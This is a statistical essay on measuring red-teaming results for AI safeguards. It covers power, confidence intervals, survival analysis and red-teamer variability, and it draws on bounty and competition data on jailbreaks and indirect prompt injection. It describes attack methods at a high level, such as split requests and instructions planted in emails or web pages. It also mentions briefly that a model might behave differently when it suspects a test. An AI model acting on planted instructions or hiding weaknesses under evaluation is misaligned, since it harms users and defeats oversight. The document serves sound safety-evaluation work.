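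Take C and D. With 1,000 conversations each, the observed gap has to be at least 0.91 percentage points to count as significant, and the true gap is 0.2. Every significant result is therefore too large by a factor of more than four. Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating two quantities: the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect, and the share of significant results that point in the wrong direction. For the running example they come out as follows:

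| Comparison | True gap | Power | Average significant gap | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results favoring the worse recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 1.0 points | 45% | 1.5 points | 1.5 | under 0.1% |
| B and D | 0.5 points | 17% | 1.2 points | 2.5 | 1% |
| C and D | 0.2 points | 7% | 1.1 points | 5.6 | 12% |

The average significant gap is about the same in every row, so we can infer little about the true gap from its size. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and significant results in the wrong direction become a problem below about 10%.

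Their main example is a survey of nearly 3,000 people, in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter first. Most known influences on a baby's sex change the chance of a girl by about 1 point or less. If the true effect were 1 point, a significant result from a survey of that size would overstate the effect eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

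Statisticians disagree about how useful Type M and Type S error calculations are. *Do "underpowered" tests "exaggerate" population effects?* (2022) argues that only someone who already has good evidence of the true value can call an estimate exaggerated. In *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, Gelman (2016) says he does not typically use the calculations, preferring not to summarize results by significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, given how forcefully Gelman and Carlin's original article recommended them.

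The developer doesn't know the true gap between the two rates, but before a campaign it can calculate power for a range of plausible gaps, based on how much similar recipes have differed in the past. It should not put the observed gap into the power formula afterward. Fayers and Machin point out that a non-significant gap used this way always gives a power below 50%, so the calculation adds nothing to the original result. A confidence interval is more useful because it shows which true gaps are compatible with the data.

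### Error bars for small counts

The sample-size formula and the usual 95% confidence interval, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, both rely on the bell curve. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this when there are many observations. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the interval on simulated evaluations and found that with 100 observations it contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. When no attacks succeed, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true success rate is certain to be zero.

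Those simulations spread the true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, but the usual interval is less reliable when the true rate is low. If the true rate is 1% and there are 100 attacks, 37% of studies will see no successes, and the interval will contain the true rate only about 63% of the time. With 1,000 attacks, coverage is still about 93%. Bowyer and colleagues warn about evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, but for rare events the number of successes matters more than the number of attacks, so a thousand conversations with ten successes are still a small sample.

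For a single rate, they recommend the Wilson interval. It includes every true rate that is consistent with the observed count, judged by the standard error which that rate would imply. If D is broken 10 times in 1,000, the Wilson interval runs from 0.54% to 1.83%, while the usual one runs from 0.38% to 1.62%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson after simulating evaluations with up to 100 items. Both studies advise against the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed data many times, because its intervals are usually too narrow in small samples.

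Fisher's exact test is the traditional choice for comparing two rates in small samples. It keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% at any sample size, but it is conservative. It would reduce the power for comparing A with D from 45% to just under 40%, and detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% would take about 5,060 attacks per recipe instead of 4,670.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian calculation. It starts by treating each rate as equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, updates this with the observed counts, and gives the probability that one recipe is safer than the other. If the counts match their averages, with 20 successes against A and 10 against D, the probability that D is safer is more than 96%, although the ordinary two-sided test does not find a significant difference. With 12 successes against C and 10 against D, the probability that D is safer is about 66%.

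A developer who has to release something will probably find 66% more helpful than "not significant". But the starting assumption fits finalists poorly. They have all passed the same tests, so their rates are probably low and close together, and accounting for this would move both probabilities toward 50%.

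## What can be learned when attacks almost never succeed?

In the running example, red-teamers succeed 10 to 20 times in 1,000 conversations with each finalist. Some safeguards are far harder to break. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported 21 high-risk vulnerabilities in nearly 1.7 million attempts on four versions of Anthropic's classifiers. A comparison like this can have very little power even with an enormous number of attempts, because power depends on the number of successes.

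### Testing the four counts

Each red-teamer had to find a single prompting method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded the answers against checklists, and an answer passed if it got at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards.

An exact conditional test suits such small counts and extends the earlier coin-toss comparison to unequal numbers of attempts. If two versions are equally vulnerable, then given the total number of vulnerabilities found, the probability that any one of them was found in a particular version equals that version's share of the attempts. *Statistical methods on detecting differentially expressed genes for RNA-seq data* describes how geneticists use the same test to compare counts of gene fragments.

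The last-generation version received 695,000 attempts and the exchange classifier 226,000, or 24.5% of the total. If they were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would have about 3.7 of their 15 vulnerabilities. It had two. The chance of two or fewer is

P(0) + P(1) + P(2) = 1.5% + 7.1% + 16.3% ≈ 25%

This is the one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this favorable to the newer version if there were no real difference. The same calculation for each newer version gives:

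| Newer version | Vulnerabilities in newer and last-generation versions | Expected in newer version if equally vulnerable | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | 2 and 13 | 3.7 | 0.25 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 and 13 | 8.1 | 0.11 |
| Production grade | 1 and 13 | 3.1 | 0.15 |

A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a one-sided p-value of 0.025 or less, and these are all well above that. Even if red-teamers had found nothing in the production version, its p-value would have been 0.038, so the campaign was too short to show that this version was better than the last generation.

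The 95% confidence interval for the production version's rate runs from less than 0.01 to 1.8 times the last generation's rate. Exact methods are conservative with so few events. *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* compares five methods for calculating such intervals and finds that the exact one always gives the widest, although all five nearly agree once there are 60 cases. One of the alternatives, which gives half weight to the observed count, would lower the p-value for the production version from 0.15 to 0.09.

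The newer versions are even harder to rank against each other. The exchange classifier and the production version had three vulnerabilities between them, and even if all three had been in the exchange classifier, the p-value would have been 0.15. *Statistical tests to compare motif count exceptionalities*, which applies the exact test to patterns in DNA, points out that with very small totals no result can be significant. If two recipes face equal numbers of attacks, a two-sided test needs at least six successes, all against the same recipe, to reach significance.

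The evidence of progress is strongest when the three newer versions are combined. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000. The one-sided p-value of about 0.045 is suggestive, but the result is not significant in a two-sided test, and I chose the grouping after seeing the counts. If the observed rates were the true ones, distinguishing the last generation from the production version with 80% power would take about a million attempts on each.

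### The case for the production version

Cunningham and colleagues argue from the exchange classifier's design as well as from the counts. Attackers had beaten the previous generation by splitting up harmful requests or disguising the answers. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the request that produced it, which gives a good reason to expect an improvement before seeing any counts.

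The researchers also tested classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teaming. The production version combines a small separate classifier with a probe, a simple program that reads the protected model's internal activity. In these tests, combinations of this kind let through fewer harmful answers than either part alone. The researchers tested every classifier on the same attacks, which makes the comparison fairer than a comparison between red-teaming campaigns. However, they chose the weights of each combination on the same test set, and recorded attacks cannot adapt to a new defense.

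The number of attacks that got answers to all eight questions also fell, from four against the previous generation to one against the exchange classifier and none against the two later versions. If the first two versions and the last two were equally vulnerable, there would be only about a 5% chance of all five attacks being against the first two. But the team changed the campaign's rules between the second and third versions, so it is hard to tell whether the drop came from the new rules or from lower vulnerability.

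Besides replacing four of the questions, the team gave red-teamers the old ones, with their checklists, for practice. Access no longer used up credits, and the maximum reward rose to $35,000. These changes should have made breaks easier to find, which would make the later results more impressive. However, the team also reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. An attack that answered six or seven still counted as a high-risk vulnerability, but red-teamers had less reason to pursue one.

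The protected model changed as well, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little for the comparison between the last-generation classifier and the exchange classifier, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The red-teamers may also have differed between versions, since they joined an open bounty program and were not assigned to versions as they would be in an experiment. The attempt counts include only users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. This sensibly excludes people who wanted free access for other purposes, but it makes the denominator depend partly on the classifier being tested.

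Experts outside the bounty program used substantial effort and automated tools to find attacks that worked against the two-stage cascade across the questions. Inside the program, 569,000 attempts had produced no attack that got answers to all eight questions.

### What a clean result rules out

A result of zero successes still gives an upper limit on the true rate. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance that n independent attacks all fail, equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

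p = 3/n

By the rule of three, if no attack succeeds in 1,000 conversations, the developer can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. For the 569,000 attempts on the two-stage cascade, the upper limit on complete breaks is about five per million attempts. That limit applies only to attempts like those in the bounty program, not to attempts by the outside experts.

Two recipes with zero successes each get the same limit if they faced the same number of attacks, so the limit cannot rank them. Suppose attacks succeeded a tenth as often against all four finalists, with A at 0.2% and D at 0.1%. In 1,000 conversations with each recipe, an average of two attacks would succeed against A and one against D. Fewer attacks would succeed against A, the more dangerous recipe, than against D about 18% of the time, and the two would tie about 21% of the time.

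Kaur measures how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Take two hypotheses about a recipe: its success rate is either some higher value or half that value. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower rate. A ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence at all. For 1,000 conversations the ratios are:

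| Higher and lower rates | Chance of no successes at higher rate | Chance of no successes at lower rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.004% | 0.67% | 0.006 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 37% | 61% | 0.61 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 90% | 95% | 0.95 |

Suppose the developer initially considers the two rates equally likely. In the top row, a clean result reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50% to below 1%. In the bottom row, it reduces the probability only to 49%, because failures are so rare that a clean result was almost certain at either rate.

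Kaur calculates that shifting the odds tenfold toward the lower rate takes 458 attempts without a success when the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1%, and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. The shift needed depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Someone who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a hundredfold shift, which takes about twice as many attempts.

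One success can be weaker evidence than zero successes, and it can even count in a model's favor. In 520 attempts, about five successes are expected at a 1% rate and between two and three at a 0.5% rate, so observing only one favors the lower rate. When the rates being compared are much lower, such as 0.01% and 0.005%, one success is more informative than zero, because it nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while zero successes barely change them.

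### Attackers who can tell recipes apart

Better attackers can make a clean result, in which no attack succeeds, more informative, but a high success rate alone is not enough. Kaur compares how often a procedure breaks an unsafe model with how often it breaks an acceptably safe one. The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on how many times more likely that result is for the safe model than for the unsafe one.

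Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a campaign breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A clean campaign, one that doesn't break the model, is then nine times as likely with the safe model, so it shifts the odds ninefold toward safe. If the campaign instead breaks the safe model 85% of the time, five clean campaigns together shift the odds by a factor of only 7.6. If it breaks both 90% of the time, a clean campaign is equally likely with either model and gives no evidence about which was tested.

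For the four finalists as originally described, a campaign of 50 conversations leaves D unbroken 60.5% of the time and A 36.4% of the time. A campaign with no successful attack therefore multiplies the odds that a recipe is as safe as D, rather than only as safe as A, by 1.7. The developer could learn more by hiring people who can break A nearly every time but still often fail against D. People who break every recipe are excellent at finding failures, but their results can't help the developer choose between recipes unless the comparison uses more than whether each one was broken.

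To interpret a clean result, the developer needs a positive control, a model with a known weakness that the red-teamers attack under the same conditions. A model trained with an older recipe could serve as the control. If red-teamers break the control in 18 of 20 campaigns and D in none, that is some evidence that D is harder to break. If they also fail against the control, they may be weak attackers. Kaur warns that a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test can undermine this comparison, because red-teamers may detect the weakness in the control but miss it in the finalist.

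### Partial successes

With a yes-or-no outcome, an answer that just misses the threshold is scored the same as a flat refusal. A graded score distinguishes the two, which can considerably reduce the sample needed. Suppose one recipe gives full harmful answers in 1% of conversations and at least partly harmful ones in 10%, and another recipe has half those rates. Comparing the recipes on full harmful answers takes 4,670 conversations per recipe, but comparing them on at least partly harmful answers takes only 430.

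*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) shows how to analyze graded outcomes without choosing one threshold. The study used harmfulness ratings from 18 people on 363 prompts. Its statistical model estimates the factor by which switching from one AI model to another multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale. It also gives each rater and each prompt a separate baseline, since some raters are stricter than others and some prompts draw out worse answers.

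The gain from graded scoring depends on whether recipes that reduce partial harm also reduce serious harm. A model trained to help safely can give more borderline answers than one trained to refuse, but fewer dangerous ones. A graded comparison could then favor the wrong recipe with high confidence. The developer should check on earlier models whether partial scores predict serious failures, and decide before the campaign how much a partial success counts.

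Another option is to count how many goals an attack achieves. Anthropic's campaigns recorded this on a scale from zero to eight, and the high-risk threshold discards much of that detail. An attack that gets answers to all eight questions is clearly worse than one that gets answers to six. But a method that works on one question is likely to work on others, so the questions are not independent trials. The count describes how serious a break is, and it adds less to the sample size than it appears to.

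### Time to the first break

The time needed to break a model can distinguish between models that all eventually break. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested, so comparing only whether each system broke would have found no differences. But the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months.

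When a red-teamer spends 20 hours on D without breaking it, the time to break is more than 20 hours, but nobody knows how much more. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Leaving it out would make D look weaker than it is, because only the quick breaks would remain. Recording 20 hours as the time to break would also make D look weaker than it is.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the successful red-teamer took 30 hours to find the one high-risk vulnerability in the production version. The whole campaign found one vulnerability in 1,736 hours, with a 95% interval of roughly 310 to 69,000 hours per vulnerability. They note that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time of any version. But the last generation had 13 vulnerabilities, and the minimum of 13 discovery times is usually shorter than a single discovery time. They acknowledge that such measures depend heavily on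 the amount of red-teaming.

Survival analysis handles censoring properly. Medical researchers developed it for patients who are still alive when a study ends. It compares each recipe's hazard, which is the chance of a break in the next hour given that none has happened yet. The usual method, the log-rank test, calculates the probability that each break would be on A if the recipes were equally safe. If 15 attempts on A and 18 on D are still running when a break occurs, that probability is 15/33. The test then adds up the differences between the observed and expected breaks on A.

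*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies survival analysis to red-teaming of AI agents, measuring time as the number of attack strategies tried before the first break. It gives each harmful goal its own baseline hazard and estimates how much the language of the attack multiplies that hazard. A developer could use the same model to estimate the effect of the safety-training recipe instead of the language, so that differences in difficulty between goals would not distort the comparison between recipes.

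The power still depends on the number of breaks. With 20 red-teamers on each of two recipes, there can be at most 40 first breaks, fewer than the 65 that Schoenfeld's formula requires to detect a halved hazard. So the power cannot exceed about 59%. The table shows what happens for A and D if each person holds more conversations, still treating the conversations as independent and ignoring that the same people attack both recipes.

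| Conversations per campaign | Campaigns that break A | Campaigns that break D | Power comparing yes or no | Power comparing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 39% | about 30% | about 35% |
| 150 | 95% | 78% | about 37% | about 53% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 95% | under 2% | about 58% |

Recording the time to a break adds a great deal of information when almost all campaigns succeed, but little when most end without a break and are therefore censored. *Statistical Inference Methods for Two Crossing Survival Curves* reports simulations with 20 patients per group in which the power of the log-rank test fell from 78% with no censoring to 67% when 20% of the observations were censored, and to below 40% when 60% were.

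Like counting by campaign, measuring the time to the first break ignores repeat successes with the same method. However, the log-rank test assumes that censoring is unrelated to how close an attempt was to success, so red-teamers should stop at a fixed limit and not when a recipe starts to seem impossible to break. Working time is also hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues estimated their campaign's hours with a method from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which counts short intervals in which a red-teamer sent at least one query. Sharma and colleagues set the interval length by comparison with the hours red-teamers reported in a survey, and they warn that those reports may be too high.

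### The price of a break

A test can measure cost instead of time. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, did this for four leading models in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 1,500 prewritten attacks. A program generated 1,000 by random combination, and an experienced red-teamer composed the other 500. Unlike the human campaigns that the finalists face, these attacks did not adapt to the models' replies. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one field.

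The researchers then estimated what an attacker with their tools would spend to find a universal attack by random search:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
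| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The costs separate Grok and Gemini from the other two models, but they cannot rank Claude against GPT, because neither broke and every value for both is censored. The $14,200 figure, which comes from the rule of three, is a lower limit on the average cost of finding a universal attack among attacks of this kind, if one exists. A lucky attacker might pay less, and the cost might be very different for someone using adaptive attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says that the result is "not a certificate of safety".

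The dollar amounts depend a lot on how they are calculated. The announcement gives $24 for Grok's cyber safeguards, while the technical report's more elaborate estimate, which allows for near-duplicate attacks, is $206. The estimate is $954 for an attacker who fully tests every candidate without screening first. Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions and found that the order of the models stayed the same, which matters more for a ranking than the exact amounts.

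In biology, even Grok and Gemini have censored values, and the judge may be part of the reason. Timm and colleagues checked the judge against human labels and found that it had missed a third of the successful biology attacks. If it missed successes at that rate on every request, an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. Ten of the expert's biology attacks did pass the threshold against the older Grok 4.3, but the missing biology breaks are still weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

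A lower threshold or an average success rate might separate Claude from GPT, but judge errors would then matter more. Human reviewers checked 100 randomly chosen responses from an older Claude model and 100 from an older GPT model, and found no successful attacks. The judge had flagged two of the GPT responses and none of the Claude ones, so a ranking based on those flags would have reflected only the judge's errors.

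### From small budgets to large ones

If attacks rarely succeed in a small test, a developer might try to predict what would happen with many more attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this for automated attacks that repeat the same request, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They made 100 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests and predicted the share of requests for which at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points.

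A simpler method, with an average error of 12.04 points, assumes that each request's observed success rate is its true rate. A request that has never succeeded in 100 attempts then never will. Feng and colleagues instead assume that the true rates vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. If S(n) is the share of requests that succeed at least once in n attempts, the share after a larger number N is approximately

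S(N) = 1 − [1 − S(n)] × (n/N)^α

The data determine α, which controls how quickly the share of requests that have not yet succeeded falls with more attempts. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the prediction is that 84% will have succeeded after 1,000.

Such predictions can change a ranking. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack succeeded less often than another when each had a single attempt per request, but more often when each had 15. With 1,000 attempts, it succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the other on 75.2%, according to the same judge. A developer should therefore decide how persistent an attacker it wants to defend against before comparing recipes.

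However, every combination in the study reached at least 72% after 1,000 attempts, so its accuracy is weak evidence about finalists that almost never break. Suppose that only 5% of goals have broken after 100 attempts each. The full beta calculation then predicts about 18% after 1,000 attempts if α is 0.1 and 34% if α is 1. The broken goals would have broken an average of 1.3 times each in the first case and 1.05 times in the second. With eight broken goals, that is about 11 successes compared with 8, a difference far too small to tell the two cases apart.

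In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study the probability that each query produces a certain behavior, even if that probability is tiny. This is more informative than recording only success or failure, because it distinguishes a query that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts from one that never succeeds. They find that the largest probabilities in a sample grow predictably with the number of queries, which lets them forecast model failures across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested.

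Both methods forecast the results of further queries of the same kind. But a human expert's hundredth attempt may draw on lessons from the previous 99, so the chance of success can rise during a campaign, and much faster for some people than for others.

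## How much do red-teamers differ, and what does that do to the sample?

Red-teamers differ a lot in how often they succeed and how many attacks they make, but the calculations so far have treated them as interchangeable. Because success rates differ, two conversations by the same person tend to turn out alike, so the second adds less information than a conversation by someone new.

### A few people do most of the work

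Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks in 2021 and 2022, and about 80% of them came from roughly 50 people, or 15% of the participants. The researchers also estimated how good each person was at drawing out harmful answers, and some were clearly better than others. But the people who made the most attacks were not necessarily the most skilled. Most of the workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some reused a template with minor changes to finish faster.

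Experienced red-teamers still differ from one another. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of Anthropic's safeguard. Most had done such work before, but some did it as a hobby and others hunted for security flaws full-time.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that shows the same concentration. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and government institutes. Participants planted instructions in material an AI agent would read, such as an email or a web page, to try to make the agent do something harmful without telling its user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

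The top 50 participants made about 88% of the attempts and about 88% of the successful ones. If the same 50 people led both counts, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else, so as a group they were more active but not more skilled. But some individuals' discoveries had wide effects. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and four of those groups each came from a single person. The largest group worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. If a separate team had attacked each model, only one model would have faced the person who discovered those attacks.

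### Does the competition rank models or attackers?

Participants in the competition could choose which model to attack and switch at any time. The organizers gave the models different random names for each participant so that reputations would not influence the choice. The list was alphabetical, and its first model was the default, so the default varied from person to person.

Dziemian and colleagues argue that the ranking reflects the models rather than the attackers. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers each, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher success rates. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace, and the ranking stayed largely the same throughout. The main trends also held when the organizers reran a selection of successful attacks on every model.

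This is good evidence for the large differences, but models with similar numbers of attackers may still have faced different levels of skill or effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 received 12,000. Participants saw results immediately, so they could return to a model they had already broken and use a variation of the same attack. The organizers removed only exact duplicates, so each successful variation counted as another success. This probably exaggerates the gap between weak and strong models more often than it reverses their order.

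The success rate also depends on what participants chose to submit. They could look at a model's response before deciding whether to have it judged, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. The rest counted as failures, even if some would have passed. A team that submits every promising response will therefore record a higher success rate than an equally skilled team that submits fewer of them.

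The tests also differed between models. GPT-5.1 was tested only in the second wave, and three models that could not process images were not tested on eight scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that effort was uneven and that they judged each attack only once, although the same attack did not always work again on the same model.

### Why skill is hard to measure

A person's number of successes depends on much more than skill, and it may have an upper limit. Gray Swan (2025) reports that the top five participants in an earlier challenge, run with the UK AI Security Institute, tied at 924 "unique breaks". The sixth had 910 and the tenth 835. The challenge covered 44 forbidden behaviors, and 924 is 21 × 44, so these five had probably broken every combination of model and behavior that counted. The organizers ranked the five by speed.

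A ceiling like this hides differences between the best attackers, just as counting by campaign does when nearly everyone breaks every recipe.

Red-teamers also improve as they work. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), 20 people spent up to 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express prejudice against graduates of regional universities in South Korea. Most struggled at first but improved markedly after their first success. Many reused what had worked, and one participant took the same approach in five of eight attacks.

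Learning by red-teamers can distort a comparison if recipes are added to the campaign at different times. OpenAI's o3 was added late to the month-long challenge with the UK institute, in which nearly 2,000 people took part. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the challenge, warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3, presumably because participants had already practiced on other models. But long campaigns can also wear people out. Participants in the Korean study reported much more distress after the session than before it.

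Red-teamers also differ in what they specialize in. The Korean participants had all attended regional universities, and they drew on their own experiences of discrimination to design attacks. In the 2026 competition, the methods that worked best against coding agents were almost entirely different from those that worked best against agents using other tools. A person who is excellent at finding one recipe's weakness may be average at finding another's, so two teams with the same general ability can get different results if they have different specialists.

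### What difference do instructions make?

Instructions may account for part of what looks like skill. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. They then rewrote the instructions from each of five real exercises to name different harms in more or less detail, producing 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers tried them on five open-weight models.

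| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

Instructions can also change the gap between two models. When the instructions described harm to people's autonomy in general terms, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time against one Mistral model and 23.8% against another. When they named one specific harm of that kind, the rates were 21.4% and 9.7%, so the gap grew from 2.8 to 11.7 percentage points.

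No humans took part in this experiment, so the effects on expert red-teamers might be different. The number of attacks also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The experiment produced 20,812 usable results, but whether the instructions included examples depended only on which of the five original texts they came from. The test of examples is therefore essentially a comparison of five texts, which also differ in other ways. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Similarly, length varied among only 45 texts, and their statistical model has no term for similarities among attacks from the same text.

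The developer should still give every red-teamer the same written instructions for all four recipes and publish those instructions with the results, or at least describe them if publishing them would help attackers.

### What a thousand conversations are worth

The intra-class correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation in outcomes due to differences between groups, here red-teamers. It also equals the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations by the same person. If ρ is 0, everyone has the same chance of success. If it is 1, each person either always succeeds or always fails, so a second conversation by the same person adds no information.

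Suppose that a person holds m conversations with one recipe, and that the outcome of each has variance σ². If they were independent, the variance of their total would be mσ². Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of conversations, so the variance of the total is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the correlation inflates the variance. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the number of independent conversations that would be equally informative.

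In the running example, suppose the developer hires a separate team of 20 people for each recipe, 80 in all, and each person holds 50 conversations. If ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, and the 1,000 conversations for each recipe give as much information as about 290 independent ones. The power to detect the difference between A and D falls from 45% to 17%.

At low success rates, even a correlation of 0.05 implies large differences in skill. For D, where the average success rate is 1%, it means that individual red-teamers' rates have a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. If these rates follow a beta distribution, about 78% of red-teamers will not break D in 50 conversations. In a team of 20, four or five people would typically account for all ten expected successes.

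More conversations per person soon stop helping, because they measure the same 20 people more precisely without showing how other people would do. However many conversations these 20 hold, they can never be worth more than 20/ρ, or 400, independent ones. Adding people has no such limit:

| Red-teamers per recipe | Conversations each | Total conversations | Equivalent independent conversations | Power to separate A and D |
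|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 290 | 17% |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 336 | 19% |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 385 | 21% |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 580 | 29% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 690 | 33% |
| 160 | 50 | 8,000 | 2,319 | 80% |

A total of 1,000 conversations provides more than twice as much information when 100 people hold 10 each as when 20 people hold 50 each. But the developer has to recruit and train every new person, and ten conversations may be too few for anyone to learn how a recipe behaves. For 80% power, the developer would need about 160 experts per recipe, or 640 for all four, which is hardly realistic.

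The results depend heavily on ρ. At 0.01, the original 1,000 conversations are equivalent to about 670 independent ones, and at 0.10 to only about 170. The developer could estimate ρ from earlier campaigns, but only those with similar success rates. If everyone's success rate were ten times lower, ρ would also be about ten times lower, even though the ratio of the best red-teamer's success rate to the average one's would be the same.

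Uneven effort increases the design effect. The m in the formula then becomes the sum of each person's squared conversation count, divided by the total number of conversations, which gives more weight to prolific people. Suppose 145 people made the 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, and 50 of them made 88% of the attempts in equal shares. With ρ = 0.05, the design effect would be about 10, twice what it would be if all 145 had made the same number of attempts.

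Under these assumptions, Opus's 0.5% is still clearly lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a success rate of 1.0%. If Sonnet received as many attempts as Opus, the gap between them would be 4.5 standard errors with independent attempts and only about 1.4 after the correction. (Many people probably attacked both models, which would make the comparison somewhat more precise.)

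### Analyzing the results

The simplest valid analysis computes one success rate per red-teamer and compares the 20 rates for A with the 20 rates for D. This works well if everyone has the same number of conversations.

Another method is to resample red-teamers. An analyst draws 20 people at random from each team, allowing repeats, and keeps every conversation from each person drawn. She calculates the difference between the two recipes, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval. Resampling individual conversations instead would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow.

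The intervals that Dziemian and colleagues published for different kinds of agents may have this problem. For agents using tools, the success rate was 4.82%, with an interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow would require about 90,000 independent attempts, but the competition had only 464 participants. If 50 people made 88% of those attempts in equal shares and ρ was 0.05, the interval should be about eight times as wide.

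Even resampling whole people gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few people. A small group usually shows less variation than the population it came from, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 doesn't account for the uncertainty about how much people vary. If people's success rates followed a bell curve, an interval based on five people would be about 63% as wide as it should be, and one based on 20 people about 91%. A t-test on each person's success rate corrects for this. With five people, it uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96.

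Real success rates probably vary much more unevenly between red-teamers than a bell curve would imply, so even the t-test can mislead. With ρ = 0.05, a team of five would record no successes against D about 29% of the time, compared with 8% if everyone were equally skilled. Resampling those five people would then give an interval of zero width. Arawjo's software for analyzing AI evaluations reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations. Fifteen is a sensible minimum for red-teamers too, because people rather than conversations are the nearest thing to independent observations.

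A mixed model can take more into account. In its simplest form, it estimates

log-odds of success = baseline + effect of recipe + effect of person

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The model treats the people as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. It can also include the difficulty of the goal and how much practice the red-teamer has had. Ganguli and colleagues fitted a similar model, which also allowed for the harmfulness of the intended attack and the platform that supplied the worker, and their main results still held.

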